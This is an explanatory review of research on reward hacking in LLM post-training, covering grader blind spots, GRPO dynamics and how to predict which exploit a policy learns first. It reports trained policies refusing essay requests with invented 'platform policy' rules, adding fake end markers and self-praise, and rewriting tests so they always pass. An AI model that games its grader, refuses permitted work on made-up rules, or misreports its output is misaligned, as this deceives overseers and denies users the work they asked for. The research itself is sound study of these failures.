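Essays and advice have no final answer to match, so developers have hoped that a judge that reasons before scoring would be harder to fool. Yixin Liu and colleagues at Meta and Yale tested this in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*. Their reference grader, gpt-oss-120b, scored about 164,000 responses on a scale of 0 to 9. They used these scores to fine-tune Qwen3 judges with 1.7 to 14 billion parameters. Some judges gave only a score. Others, with up to 8 billion parameters, reasoned first and were trained to imitate the reasoning gpt-oss-120b wrote for its scores. Each judge then supplied the reward for training three small policies with GRPO for up to 1,200 steps.

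Before training, the two kinds of judge differed little. In the table, an agreement of 100 means that a judge always matches gpt-oss-120b.

| Judge used in training | Agreement with gpt-oss-120b | How gpt-oss-120b scored the policies |
|---|---|---|
| 14B, score only | 87.8 | Rose, then collapsed |
| 14B, score only, with rubrics | 89.7 | Rose, then collapsed |
| 4B, reasoning | 85.9 | Kept rising |
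| 8B, reasoning | 89.3 | Kept rising |
| 8B, reasoning, without imitating gpt-oss-120b | 86.0 | Rose, then collapsed |

Among the judges that gave only a score, larger ones delayed the collapse but didn't prevent it. Rubrics written by gpt-oss-120b and KL penalties with weights from 0.001 to 0.1 didn't prevent it either. The later decline in some policies under a reasoning judge occurred with the smallest one, which had 1.7 billion parameters. With the 4B and 8B reasoning judges, the scores gpt-oss-120b gave rose slowly for 700 to 1,000 steps and then climbed quickly to high levels.

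Liu and colleagues read the high-scoring responses and found refusals justified by invented rules. One prompt asked for at least 350 words on habits to change in order to become successful. The Llama-3.1-8B policy refused, claiming that "platform policy" forbade it to write essays. It then added a line saying the response had ended, a comment that the response had "correctly refused the task", and made-up rules against essays, texts of 350 words and advice about habits. The grader, gpt-oss-120b, treated these rules as real in its reasoning and noted that there was "no adversarial content". It gave the refusal a 9, the highest score. The policy used the same strategy in all of the more than 100 responses that the researchers inspected.

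The judging prompt already marked where the response began and ended, and included an instruction to give very low scores to responses designed to win high ones. Liu and colleagues rewrote the prompt several times to target this trick, but the trick still worked on gpt-oss-120b.

The trick also worked on a judge from outside the experiment. On Arena-Hard-V2, a public benchmark, GPT-4.1 compares a model's responses with those of a baseline model. On creative writing, the Llama policy beat the baseline, Gemini 2.0 Flash, 89.6% of the time, which placed it between Gemini 2.5 (85.2%) and o3 (92.4%). On the benchmark's harder technical prompts it won only 39.1% of the time, and the policies built on the two Qwen models didn't do as well.

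A second Llama policy, trained with a reasoning judge that compared pairs of responses, scored 90.8% on creative writing and 86.2% on the technical prompts using a different strategy. It added fake end-of-file markers and praise for itself, and it restated the user's request with extra requirements that its own response met. GPT-4.1 tended to treat these as the user's real requirements and mark down the other response for missing them.

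Policies scored higher with gpt-oss-120b when the judge used to train them reasoned more like gpt-oss-120b. The 8B judge that reasoned before scoring but had never imitated gpt-oss-120b's reasoning produced policies that collapsed like those of the score-only judges. Judges that had imitated shorter reasoning, averaging 43 or 200 tokens instead of 982, also produced weaker policies on average. This is probably not the benefit developers hoped for from reasoning, since the likeliest explanation is that the imitating judges had inherited some of gpt-oss-120b's blind spots, so tricks that worked on them also worked on gpt-oss-120b. No experiment tested this explanation directly, for example by scoring the same policies with a reference grader that had no part in training the judges and then having people check the result.

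These results don't contradict the good performance of xVerify, which gives verdicts without reasoning. xVerify only has to check whether a short answer matches one known to be correct, while a judge of essays has no such answer to compare against.

### When graders share a weakness

One model grader cannot certify another if the same responses fool both, so adding graders helps less than it would if their errors were independent. Zhou had judges from three model families regrade the self-play policy's wrong answers. After training, all three judges accepted 55% of these answers. The strictest judge alone accepted 57%, so adding the other two lowered the acceptance rate by only two percentage points. If the judges had made their errors independently, all three would have accepted about 47%.

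Training pushes the policy toward the weakness that the judges share. Of 255 wrong answers that all three judges newly accepted after training, 117 replaced answers that none of the three had accepted. Using the three-judge panel as the reward made the problem worse. The share of wrong answers that passed all three rose from 41% to 73%, and a fourth judge that never supplied reward, Qwen3-14B, went from accepting 56% of them to 85%.

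This affects how to interpret other measurements that rely on model judges. In the rubric experiments of Mahmoud and colleagues, the exploitation rate did not count any trick that fooled even one of the three panel judges. A falling reference score is good evidence that something has gone wrong, but a rising score is much weaker evidence that nothing has.

A useful check therefore has to use something the policy's response can't influence, such as an answer key, a program that runs the code, or a solution the judge has already committed to. None of these is available for essays and advice, so someone has to read the responses. In the experiment with reasoning judges, the researchers discovered by reading responses that their best-scoring policy was refusing to write essays.

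## How training turns a small bias into a habit

A grader's weaknesses are present from the first step of training, but policies often take hundreds of steps to exploit one, and may then exploit it in almost every answer. The training objective explains how a modest bonus from the grader can come to affect almost every answer, and much of the timing depends on how training samples and compares answers.

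### What the objective favours

When a run includes a KL penalty, training looks for the policy π that, for each prompt, maximizes

(average reward under π) − β × KL(π ‖ π₀),

where π₀ is the starting policy and β is the weight of the penalty. This problem has a well-known exact solution, which Agrawal, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026) use in *The Hidden Bias of Process Reward Models* to show how a grader's errors distort a policy. For each answer *y*,

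new probability of *y* = old probability of *y* × exp(*r*(*y*)/β) ÷ *Z*,

where *r*(*y*) is the answer's reward and *Z* is a constant that makes the probabilities add up to 1.

Suppose the grader adds *b* to the score of any answer with a certain feature, such as a closing line of self-praise, and answers with the feature are otherwise no better or worse than the rest. Add up the new probabilities of all answers with the feature, do the same for all answers without it, and divide one total by the other. *Z* and the effect of quality cancel, which leaves

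new odds of the feature = old odds × exp(*b*/β).

With a bonus of 0.5 and a β of 0.1, the factor is exp(5), or about 148. A feature that appears in 1% of the starting policy's answers has odds of 1 to 99. Training raises them to 148 to 99, so the feature ends up in about 60% of answers. A feature that starts at 0.01% reaches only about 1.5%.

A feature's effect on quality also changes the exponent. If the feature lowers an answer's quality score by 0.2, the net bonus is 0.3, the factor falls to 20, and a feature that starts at 1% ends at about 17%. A feature that earns no bonus can also spread if answers that contain it score higher for other reasons. If they score 0.2 higher, the feature's odds rise by a factor of about 7.

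The formula is also very sensitive to β. When β is 0.01, the same bonus of 0.5 gives a factor of about 5 × 10²¹, so almost any feature the starting policy could produce should take over. Real policies don't behave like this, because the formula describes the end point of unlimited training.

### What a finite run can reinforce

A real run learns only from the answers it samples. If it samples 128 answers per step, a feature that appears in 0.01% of answers turns up about once every 78 steps. A feature that never turns up earns no reward, so training cannot reinforce it.

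Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* with a toy task that rewarded models for producing a particular film quote. The table shows how often each model produced it.

| Model | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 0.00% | 0.00% |
| Qwen2-1.5B | 0.31% | 0.71% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.48% | 10.0% |
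| Qwen2-7B | 3.52% | 99.9% |

Even Qwen2-7B made little progress for about 40 steps before speeding up. These models differ in more than their starting rates, but raising the starting rate of a single model had the same effect. When Clay and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-1.7B to produce the quote 14% of the time before reinforcement learning, it finished at 98.7% instead of 10.0%.

Partial credit weakens this limit. The original Qwen3-1.7B reached nearly 50% when the reward also counted near misses. Rubric graders give partial credit too, so a policy could learn an exploit in stages, for instance by adding one loosely relevant point at a time, even if it would never have produced the full exploit at the start.

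A pattern that is rare before training can also become common once it earns reward. In *Benign Reinforcement Learning Can Amplify Latent Backdoors* (Zhang, 2026), planted behaviours succeeded at most 0.2% of the time before reinforcement learning, and between 40% and 98% of the time afterwards on the kind of prompts used in training.

### How GRPO treats a rare success

GRPO turns rewards into advantages by subtracting the group's mean and dividing by its standard deviation. Suppose the grader gives each of eight answers a 0 or a 1 and accepts a share *q* of them. The mean is then *q*, and the sample standard deviation, as *SPPO* (2026) derives it, is √(8*q*(1 − *q*)/7). Each accepted answer therefore has the advantage

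(1 − *q*) ÷ √(8*q*(1 − *q*)/7) = √(7(1 − *q*)/(8*q*)).

| Answers accepted, out of eight | Advantage of each accepted answer | Total over accepted answers |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.47 | 2.47 |
| 4 | 0.94 | 3.74 |
| 5 | 0.72 | 3.62 |
| 7 | 0.35 | 2.47 |
| 8 | 0 | 0 |

*When Right Meets Wrong* (2026) divides by the population standard deviation instead, which gives an advantage of 2.65 for a lone accepted answer and 0.77 for each of five. Under either convention, the lone accepted answer gets about 3.4 times the advantage of an accepted answer in a group where five pass. The larger advantage is useful when the lone accepted answer is a correct solution to a hard problem. But honest attempts mostly fail on hard problems, so an exploit that fools the grader there gets the same large advantage.

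The totals help explain why exploitation often starts slowly and then accelerates. While a pattern is rare, most groups don't contain it. As it spreads, more groups contain it, and the total push within a group grows until about half the answers pass. *All Work And No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy* (2026) derives a similar feedback for competing strategies under GRPO and two related algorithms, in which a small relative advantage makes a strategy more common, which strengthens it further, until it crowds out the others.

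Dividing by the standard deviation can also give a small bias the same effect as a large one. Suppose eight answers are equally good and one earns a bonus *b*. Its reward is 7*b*/8 above the mean, and the standard deviation is about 0.35*b*, so *b* cancels and the advantage is 2.47. A bonus of 0.05 therefore has the same effect as a bonus of 0.5. The size of the bias matters only when the scores also vary because of differences in quality or random errors by the grader.

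This arithmetic does not depend on whether the grader is right. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2025) proves, under mild assumptions, that GRPO with 0/1 rewards settles at a higher success rate than the starting model's. If the grader makes mistakes, "success" means only that the grader accepted the answer, so the guarantee covers exploits as well as correct answers.

Wrongly rejecting good answers does less damage than wrongly accepting bad ones. Agrawal and colleagues prove this for best-of-*N* selection, in which a grader picks one of *N* sampled answers and no training takes place. Let *p* be the share of sampled answers that are correct and *f* the grader's false-positive rate. If the grader accepts every correct answer, the chance that it picks a correct one approaches

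*p* ÷ (*p* + (1 − *p*)*f*)

as *N* grows. With 20% correct answers and a false-positive rate of 10%, this limit is 71%, and more samples cannot raise it. A grader that rejects some correct answers but never accepts a wrong one has a limit of 100%. Training should make false positives costlier still, because it also makes the wrongly accepted answers more common.

### Injecting a known bias

With an ordinary grader, it is hard to tell which bias a policy is exploiting or when it began. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* gets around this by adding a known bias to the reward. Its environment, CHERRL, uses two judges. One scores the answer against a rubric, and the other checks only for a chosen feature:

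reward = (rubric score) + 0.5 × (1 if the feature is present, 0 if not).

Xuekang Wang and colleagues at Tsinghua University and two other institutions trained Qwen3-4B with GRPO and used Qwen3.5-27B for both judges. They used the rubric score without the bonus as their reference for quality. The judge that produced this score surely has its own biases, but in a small check by two of the researchers, its scores differed from theirs by an average of only 0.095 on a scale from 0 to 1.

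The experiments tested four biases on two datasets, VerInstruct (instruction following) and HealthBench. The lexical bias rewarded particular wording, such as "empower" on VerInstruct and "feel free" on HealthBench. The tone bias rewarded blessings and warm closing remarks, the format bias rewarded a rigid three-part structure, and the fourth bias rewarded explicit self-praise.

They dated the onset to the step by which the average bonus and the feature's share of top-scoring answers had each passed a threshold. They tried 12 pairs of thresholds and used the most common result. The ranges in the table show the earliest and latest results. The last column gives the trained policy's score on IFBench, a test of instruction following, for the VerInstruct runs and on HealthBench for the others.

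| Dataset | Bias | Onset (range) | Odds ratio | Benchmark score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VerInstruct | Lexical | 116 (115–161) | 1.09 | 27.3 |
| VerInstruct | Format | 301 (301–443) | 0.86 | 27.3 |
| VerInstruct | Self-praise | 478 (478–492) | 0.53 | 23.7 |
| VerInstruct | Tone | None | Not given | Not given |
| HealthBench | Tone | 68 (68–79) | 1.02 | 43.2 |
| HealthBench | Lexical | 91 (91–95) | 0.91 | 44.4 |
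| HealthBench | Self-praise | 460 (460–466) | 0.57 | 36.1 |
| HealthBench | Format | None | Not given | Not given |

In six of the eight settings, the policy exploited the bias, and its total reward kept rising while the rubric score stalled or fell. Wang and colleagues suspect that in the other two settings the feature was too rare for the policy to find in time.

Exploitation reduced the policies' ability. Training without a bonus raised the IFBench score from 31.7 to 33.3 and the HealthBench score from 42.8 to 47.4. All six policies that exploited a bias scored lower than the policies trained without a bonus, and four scored below the untrained model. Self-praise took the longest to appear on both datasets and lowered scores the most. By this measure, neither self-praise run had shown any exploitation by step 400.

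Arena-Hard, a general benchmark, mostly did not show the decline. The VerInstruct self-praise policy scored 10.5 on it, higher than the 8.5 of the policy trained without a bonus. Wang and colleagues suggest that Arena-Hard's judge model may share some of the preferences the policies had learned to satisfy.

### Why some biases take longer to find

Wang and colleagues call the speed with which a policy finds a bias its discoverability, and they explain it by how often the feature accompanies good answers early on. They count an answer as good if its rubric score is above 0.5, and over the first 60 steps they compute

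odds ratio = (odds of the feature among good answers) ÷ (odds of the feature among the rest).

If 20% of good answers and 30% of the rest contain self-praise, the odds ratio is (0.20/0.80) ÷ (0.30/0.70), or 0.58. A ratio below 1 means the feature is more common in worse answers, so the rubric score discourages it while the bonus encourages it. Both encourage it when the ratio is above 1.

The six runs seem to fit this explanation well. The correlation between odds ratio and onset is −0.94, or −0.83 by rank order. But the two self-praise runs account for much of it. Among the other four, the correlation is −0.64, and four points are far too few to establish a trend.

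Runs with other bonus sizes raise further doubts:

| Bonus | VerInstruct format | HealthBench lexical |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | Odds ratio 0.88, onset 316 | Odds ratio 0.79, onset 133 |
| 0.5 | Odds ratio 0.86, onset 301 | Odds ratio 0.91, onset 91 |
| 1.0 | Odds ratio 0.95, onset 262 | Odds ratio 0.87, onset 70 |

Wang and colleagues conclude that, at every bonus size, the policy took longer to find the feature with the lower odds ratio. Their figures show this only at a bonus of 0.5. At 0.3 and 1.0, the format feature had the higher ratio but still appeared much later. When measured over the first 30 steps, the format feature's ratio was higher at all three sizes.

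The most obvious rival explanation is how often the starting policy produces each feature. Wang and colleagues cite rarity to explain the two settings without exploitation, but they report no odds ratios there, so the two explanations can't be compared. Other researchers have since tested starting frequency directly, as part of a measure called exposure.

### Why some biases spread slowly once found

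CHERRL defines exploitability as how fast the policy amplifies a feature after onset. In five of the six runs, the feature's frequency rose by at least 40% within 100 steps. The exception was the format feature on VerInstruct.

Wang and colleagues suspected that the three-part structure was hard for a small model to write, so they asked Qwen3-4B to produce each feature 300 times. It succeeded 100% of the time with the lexical feature, 98.7% with tone and 95% with self-praise, but only 66% with format. The explanation is plausible, though it is based on one slow run and one difficult feature.

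The size of the bonus had little effect on how fast the format feature spread. The feature's frequency reached 20% around step 170 and 30% around step 311, whether the bonus was 0.3, 0.5 or 1.0. Wang and colleagues take this as evidence that difficulty, not reward, determines the speed. But the bonus may not have caused the rise at all, since more than tripling it made hardly any difference. The rubric judge could have been rewarding similar structures, and checking how often the feature appeared in the run without a bonus would help to settle this.

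The lexical feature on HealthBench reached 20% sooner with larger bonuses: at step 139 with a bonus of 0.3, step 93 with 0.5 and step 80 with 1.0. But more than tripling the bonus cut the time by less than half, as expected if GRPO's scaling removes part of the difference.

### Traits that spread because they accompany quality

The odds ratio points to a more general problem, because a trait that tends to appear in better answers can spread without any bonus. Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, describe this with the Price equation from evolutionary biology. For a trait that anyone can read off the answer itself,

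change in the trait's average level = Cov(ω, *s*),

where *s* is how much of the trait an answer shows and ω is the factor by which a training update changes that answer's probability. The trait becomes more common whenever the update favours answers that show it, for whatever reason. Since ω is known only after the update, the equation accounts for changes and doesn't forecast them. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) introduces another framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common.

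Soubki and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-0.5B on multiple-choice arithmetic and rewarded only correct answers. Each prompt included another person's suggested answer, which was right with a fixed probability. When suggestions were right 10% or 25% of the time, the trained policies ignored them. When they were right half the time, one of three runs ended up following almost every wrong suggestion on the test questions. At 75% and at 90%, two of three did. The reward had no error to exploit, and a control policy trained without suggestions learned to answer 99% of the test questions correctly. Runs with identical settings gave opposite results, which suggests that chance early in training can decide which strategy a policy learns.

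A model's own answers can give a grader a bias that its annotators never had. *Alignment Tampering* (Hahm, Hadfield-Menell and Lee, 2026) fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B so that its better answers to certain prompts tended to contain the word "AI" and its worse answers didn't. GPT-4.1 then ranked the answers by helpfulness and harmlessness. Between answers with similar content, GPT-4.1 preferred the one without "AI" 79.4% of the time. But because the better answers tended to contain the word, it appeared only in the preferred answer in 41% of the resulting preference pairs, and only in the rejected answer in 0.12%. A reward model trained on these pairs favoured the word in 76.9% of new pairs with similar content. Reinforcement learning against that reward model raised the share of answers containing "AI" from 19.4% to 100%.

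The increase also occurred with graders that didn't favor the word. Hahm and colleagues used four independent reward models to pick the best of up to 16 answers. All four scored answers without the word higher when the content was similar, but the word became more common as the number of answers grew. They tested these graders only in selection, not in training, though the formula for the optimal policy predicts that training would change the word's frequency in the same direction.

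The word became more frequent only when it was linked to quality. In selection with reward models trained on the policy's own answers, a weak link was enough to raise its frequency from 11.0% to 33.2%. Hahm and colleagues built the link deliberately and leave open whether ordinary training produces such links. If it does, the usual audit with matched pairs would miss the problem, since all four independent reward models passed that audit and still selected for the word.

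## Predicting the first loophole before training

Before training, a developer can measure how often the policy produces a pattern (its propensity) and the judge's false-positive rate for that pattern. Lyu and colleagues tested whether these two rates are enough to predict which of the judge's weaknesses the policy will exploit first.

### Exposure

Multiplying a pattern's propensity by its false-positive rate gives its exposure. Lyu and colleagues express it as the number of undeserved rewards to expect in one training step:

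exposure = (answers per step) × propensity × (false-positive rate).

Suppose a policy generates 256 answers per step. It writes a lone "{" in 2% of them, and the judge accepts that 60% of the time, so "{" earns about 256 × 0.02 × 0.6 = 3.1 rewards per step. It writes just "Thought process:" in 0.5% of them, and the judge accepts that 90% of the time, which earns about 1.2 rewards per step. The policy should exploit "{" first because it earns rewards more than twice as fast, even though a test of the judge alone would rank "Thought process:" as the greater danger.

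### Planting the patterns

Lyu and colleagues studied 14 families of degenerate answers, such as lone symbols, reasoning openers and bare claims of correctness. Their policy, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, wrote such answers on its own in only 19 of 174,760 samples on mathematics problems. Even if a judge accepted all of them, their combined exposure would be below 0.03, far too low for exploitation to begin in a short run.

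They therefore planted the patterns by fine-tuning the policy on 2,000 of its own correct answers, after replacing some with a fixed string from each family (or random characters, for gibberish). Each family made up 0.3%, 1.2% or 4.0% of the examples. They rotated these doses across three versions of the policy, so every pattern received every dose once, regardless of how readily the judges accepted it. This let them separate the effects of the two rates. The planting also made the policy unusual, because the strings replaced about a quarter of the examples.

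To measure propensity, Lyu and colleagues sampled each version 4,000 times on each of two sets of problems, one hard and one easy. To measure false-positive rates, they submitted each string as the answer to 471 problems. They then ran GRPO for 300 steps, with the judge's verdict as the only reward and no KL penalty. Of the 36 main runs, 24 used four core judges on both sets, nine used three further judges on the hard problems, and three were controls without planted patterns. They counted exploitation as started once one family's share of wrong but accepted answers had risen by at least five percentage points in two evaluations in a row.

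The policy exploited a pattern in 12 runs. The table shows how often each measure gave its highest score to the pattern the policy exploited first.

| Measure | Correct, out of 12 runs | AUROC in the 24 core runs |
|---|---|---|
| Exposure | 12 | 0.974 |
| False-positive rate alone | 6 | 0.937 |
| Propensity alone | 2 | 0.847 |

AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen exploited pattern has a higher score than a randomly chosen unexploited one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. By this measure, exposure is only slightly better than the false-positive rate alone, probably because many patterns are almost never accepted by the judges and so are easy to rule out. Choosing among the few plausible patterns is harder. In five of the 12 runs, the first exploit had neither the highest propensity nor the highest false-positive rate.

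The 12 runs started from three fine-tuned policies, so they are not 12 independent tests. But the result also held for other judges. With the core judges, the policy never exploited a pattern with an exposure below 1.92. Lyu and colleagues applied that cut-off to the nine runs with the three further judges, and it correctly predicted whether exploitation would occur in eight of them.

### Why exploitation occurred only on hard problems

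All 12 runs in which the policy exploited the grader used hard problems, which the original policy had solved once or twice in eight attempts. No exploitation occurred in runs on problems the original policy had solved five to seven times, even though some patterns had exposures of up to 9.4.

Early in training, the vulnerable judges accepted 19% to 23% of answers to hard problems and 61% to 67% of answers to easy ones. GRPO gives an accepted answer a larger advantage when fewer answers in its group are accepted, so an accepted exploit received about 2.6 times as much advantage on hard problems as on easy ones.

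A pattern also gains on average only if the judge accepts it more often than it accepts the policy's other answers. Lyu and colleagues combine these effects in a second score:

expected advantage = propensity × (false-positive rate − *q*) ÷ √(*q*(1 − *q*)),

where *q* is the share of the starting policy's answers that the judge accepts. A pattern with a false-positive rate of 60% gains when *q* is 20% but loses slightly when *q* is 64%. This score reached an AUROC of 0.993, mostly because it ranked patterns on easy problems lower. It was a secondary analysis, and the hard and easy problems also differed in where they came from, so difficulty may not explain the whole difference.

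### Predictions recorded before training

Patterns with higher exposure took hold sooner. Across the 12 first exploits, the fitted curve was

onset step ≈ 281 ÷ exposure^1.03,

so doubling the exposure roughly halves the wait. In the invented case above, exploitation of "{" would begin around step 89. This is the relationship one would expect if a pattern needs a fixed number of rewards to take hold, but the number varied considerably in practice, from 234 to 804.

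Lyu and colleagues then used the curve to predict the results of six new runs. To make the fine-tuning more realistic, they planted only two patterns at a time, which together made up 3% to 3.8% of the examples. In each pair, one pattern had the higher propensity and the other had the higher false-positive rate. The table shows one of the two runs for each pair.

| Judge | Planted pattern | Propensity | False-positive rate | Exposure | Predicted first onset (90% window) | Actual onset |
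|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | Boast about "advanced algorithms" | 2.1% | 61% | 3.33 | 82 (44–153) | 60 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | Claim of an unstated proof | 0.6% | 90% | 1.35 | – | None |
| Qwen2.5-7B | "{" | 2.5% | 69% | 4.33 | 62 (33–117) | 40 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | "Thought process:" | 0.7% | 86% | 1.46 | – | 50 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | Claim of an unstated proof | 1.4% | 90% | 3.23 | 84 (45–158) | 60 |
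| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | Fake system notice | 1.9% | 30% | 1.43 | – | None |

In all six runs, the policy first exploited the pattern with the higher exposure, and onset fell inside the predicted window. But the windows are wide, and exploitation always began earlier than the central prediction. The test also included no close cases, since the pattern exploited first always had more than twice the other's exposure. Lyu and colleagues dropped another planned pair because sampling error could too easily have reversed the predicted order.

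They also repeated four of the main runs with a rule that rejected one pattern, as a developer might after finding a flaw. Exposure correctly predicted the first exploit in three of the four runs, propensity alone in two, and the false-positive rate alone in none. In two runs, the rule blocked the pattern with the highest false-positive rate, and the policy exploited the same pattern as in the original run. In the other two, the rule blocked the original exploit, and the policy switched to another with a delay of only 10 or 20 steps.

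The wrong prediction was that the policy would switch to a fake system notice. The judge accepted the notice 30% of the time and the policy's answers overall 26% of the time, so producing the notice brought almost no advantage. The expected-advantage score also gave a wrong prediction in this run, though for a different pattern.

Exposure before training predicts only the first exploit. In the two-pattern run with Qwen2.5-7B shown above, "Thought process:" took hold ten steps after "{" and had replaced it by step 300. The first exploit had the lower false-positive rate in four runs, including this one, and the other pattern replaced it in three. Once the first exploit makes up most of a group, its acceptance rate becomes the average that other answers must beat. A pattern that the judge accepts more often can then become more common if the policy still produces it. In the fourth run, the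 policy had stopped producing the other pattern, and the first exploit remained dominant.

### Why the more accurate verifier fared worse

Exposure also helps explain why the policy trained by Huang and colleagues exploited their fine-tuned verifier but not the less accurate off-the-shelf model.

Lyu and colleagues trained the same starting policies against both verifiers, so propensity was equal and only the verifiers differed. The fine-tuned verifier graded the policy's ordinary answers better, with a balanced accuracy of 97.9% compared with 93.3% for the off-the-shelf model. But it accepted "Thought process:" on 61% of problems, compared with 37% for the off-the-shelf model, and the difference for "{" was larger. On hard problems, the policy exploited the fine-tuned verifier in all three runs and the off-the-shelf model in one of three. The run in which it exploited the off-the-shelf model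 was the only one of those three in which a pattern's exposure passed 1.92.

Huang and colleagues suspected that their policy was too weak to exploit the off-the-shelf model, but the verifiers' different false-positive rates can explain the result without that assumption. The original case remains slightly uncertain because they trained a larger policy without planted patterns, and nobody measured its propensities.

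These results all come from one small policy, short runs, mathematics problems with whole-number answers, and patterns that researchers already knew. A larger policy might find something outside the 14 families. Newer judges also have fewer known loopholes to predict. Only one string, "{", still often fools Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, which accepts it on 85% of problems, and Qwen3.8-27B accepts none of the strings on more than 1.5%. No pattern could reach an exposure of 0.17 with Qwen3.8-27B, so Lyu and colleagues didn't train against it. Such a judge may be safe, or it may have weaknesses that the published tricks don't cover.

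### Loopholes in code

Experiments with coding tasks can test the role of propensity separately, because a program with a loophole usually accepts the exploit every time. In *Countdown-Code*, Khalifa, Khan and colleagues (2026) gave policies an arithmetic puzzle in two files, one with the problem and one with the test. A policy could solve the puzzle, change the problem to an easier one, or rewrite the test so that it always passed. The reward depended on the test, while a hidden check measured whether the policy had solved the original puzzle.

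Khalifa and colleagues trained eight models directly with reinforcement learning, and two learned to cheat. They then fine-tuned the resistant models on 15,599 solutions written by OpenAI's o4-mini before training them with reinforcement learning. o4-mini had cheated unprompted in about 1.2% of these solutions. The fine-tuned models still almost never cheated at first, but during reinforcement learning the cheating rates of Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-8B peaked at 80% to 90%. When the researchers removed the cheating examples and repeated the experiment with Qwen2.5-7B, cheating stayed near zero.

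They also varied the share of cheating examples in a fixed set of 2,000. In all three small models tested, cheating began later with 5% than with 10% or 20%, which is consistent with higher propensity leading to earlier exploitation. Yet Llama-3.1-8B barely cheated after the same fine-tuning that affected the larger Qwen models. Its propensity may have stayed lower, but the reported starting rates are all too close to zero to tell.

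CATCH, a 2026 testbed by Shouli Wang and colleagues, also uses coding tasks with deliberate loopholes. According to Lyu and colleagues, its results show that a model's initial propensity to hack and the difficulty of earning reward both affect when reward hacking emerges. This matches what Lyu's group found with planted doses and hard problems. However, CATCH does not test which of a real judge's existing flaws a policy will exploit.

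*SimHack* (Deng, Bie and Ponomareva, 2026), the largest coding study, shows that a policy's propensity to cheat before training is a poor guide to when exploitation takes hold if the training settings change. The study recorded 325 runs on programming problems and defined onset as the step when at least half of the answers exploited a loophole. Policies that cheated more often before training sometimes took much longer to reach onset. The order of the problems, the learning rate and the number of answers per problem all affected onset, which varied even between repeated runs with identical settings.

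Deng and colleagues therefore built a simulator that tracks how likely the policy is to solve each problem, cheat on it or do neither. They fitted it to ten runs of a model with 0.6 billion parameters and used it to predict onset for a model with 4 billion under eight new combinations of settings. Its predictions of median onset were off by 11.3% on average. Estimates based on five actual runs with the same settings were off by 23.5%, because individual runs vary so much.

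This is consistent with the exposure results, which compare patterns within one run, under the same settings. But the formula for onset probably won't transfer to other settings without refitting. The simulator's limitation is that it needs earlier runs in which the policy already exploits the same loophole.

### Rewards for a single word

A reward for a particular word is even simpler, because the grader always responds to it the same way. Prime Intellect's *Systematic Reward Hacking and Prime Sprints* (2026) describes experiments in which Llama-3.2-1B was prompted to write a story about an ancient forest and secretly rewarded for using a specific word.

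| Rewarded word | Share of stories containing it before training | Steps until half contained it |
|---|---|---|
| Forgotten | 7.81% | 11 |
| Midnight | 1.56% | 18 |
| Ocean | 0.47% | 44 |
| Copper | 0.31% | 45 |
| Tuesday | 0.16% | More than 100 |

Exposure would predict this order, but not this timing. "Copper" was 25 times rarer than "forgotten" but took only about four times as long to become common. This may be partly because these figures measure when a word became common, not when its rise began, and because the learning rate was 100 times the one Lyu and colleagues used.

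Prime Intellect also found that easy tasks can encourage exploitation. In these experiments, the policy had to write short texts that met listed requirements, and the word "silver" earned a hidden bonus. The word appeared in half of the answers after 58 steps when the policy could gradually get better at meeting the requirements. It took 47 steps when the task was so easy that every answer already met the requirements, and 38 when the task was almost impossible.

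The two setups reward exploits differently, which probably explains why Lyu and colleagues saw no exploitation on easy problems. Their judge gives an accepted exploit the same reward as a correct answer, so the exploit gains little when most honest answers pass. Prime Intellect instead added the bonus to the task score. When all answers do equally well on the task, the bonus is the only difference that GRPO can reinforce. Biases towards length or formatting work more like this bonus, so easy prompts may not protect against them.

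How often a word appears also isn't enough to predict how much damage rewarding it will do. In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) trained policies on decimal arithmetic with a checker that accepted any answer containing a chosen word. According to *Checking the Checkers*, accuracy reached 85.6% with a correct checker, 64.3% when the chosen word was "Certainly" and 0.6% when it was "python". The policy rewarded for "Certainly" mostly reasoned soundly and added the word, but the one rewarded for "python" wrote code that it couldn't run and made up the output.

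Egashira and colleagues measure this difference by averaging the advantage that answers containing the word would receive from a correct checker. When the word was common, training collapsed if this average was negative, and accuracy usually stopped improving too early if it was positive. Rare words with a negative average tended to disappear, while those with a positive average could still spread. Like the odds ratio in CHERRL, this measure accounts for whether a pattern tends to accompany good answers. Exposure can leave this out for the 14 families that Lyu and colleagues tested, because those patterns contain no real answer. Exposure alone is unlikely to be enough for a bias that appears in both good and bad answers.

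### Patterns too rare to sample

Researchers can easily measure a model's propensity to use a pattern they have planted, but measuring it is much harder when the pattern is naturally rare. EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* describes attempts to study this with reinforcement learning on coding problems with 26 types of exploit. Qwen3 models learned the exploits very slowly, if at all, unless they were prompted to look for them.

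In a follow-up on leading indicators, EleutherAI instead fine-tuned GPT-OSS-20B on examples of some exploits and tested whether it would begin using others. To estimate how often it would use an exploit before the exploit was common, the researchers started its reasoning with a few words written by a copy that they had trained to exploit. They weighted each exploit that followed by

(probability that the model writes those words) ÷ (probability that the copy writes them),

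which corrects for having supplied the opening. This method, called importance sampling, should be accurate with enough samples. In practice, the first estimate was about 3 in a billion, while direct sampling found exploits in about 3 of every 10,000 answers.

The trend in the estimates was more useful. It perfectly separated six cases in which an exploit's rate later exceeded 10% from ten in which it didn't, using only the first few checkpoints. But eight of those ten came from control models trained on other data, so the test mostly distinguished models trained on exploits from those that weren't. EleutherAI acknowledges this and says the method still needs testing in reinforcement learning. The result is compatible with propensity being an early warning, but the experiment couldn't test exposure because the models weren't trained on a grader's reward.

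The estimates were too low partly because early exploits often looked accidental. At one early checkpoint, 35 of 56 exploits followed reasoning that contained no words such as "cheat" or "bypass". A search that starts from reasoning about cheating will miss these exploits.

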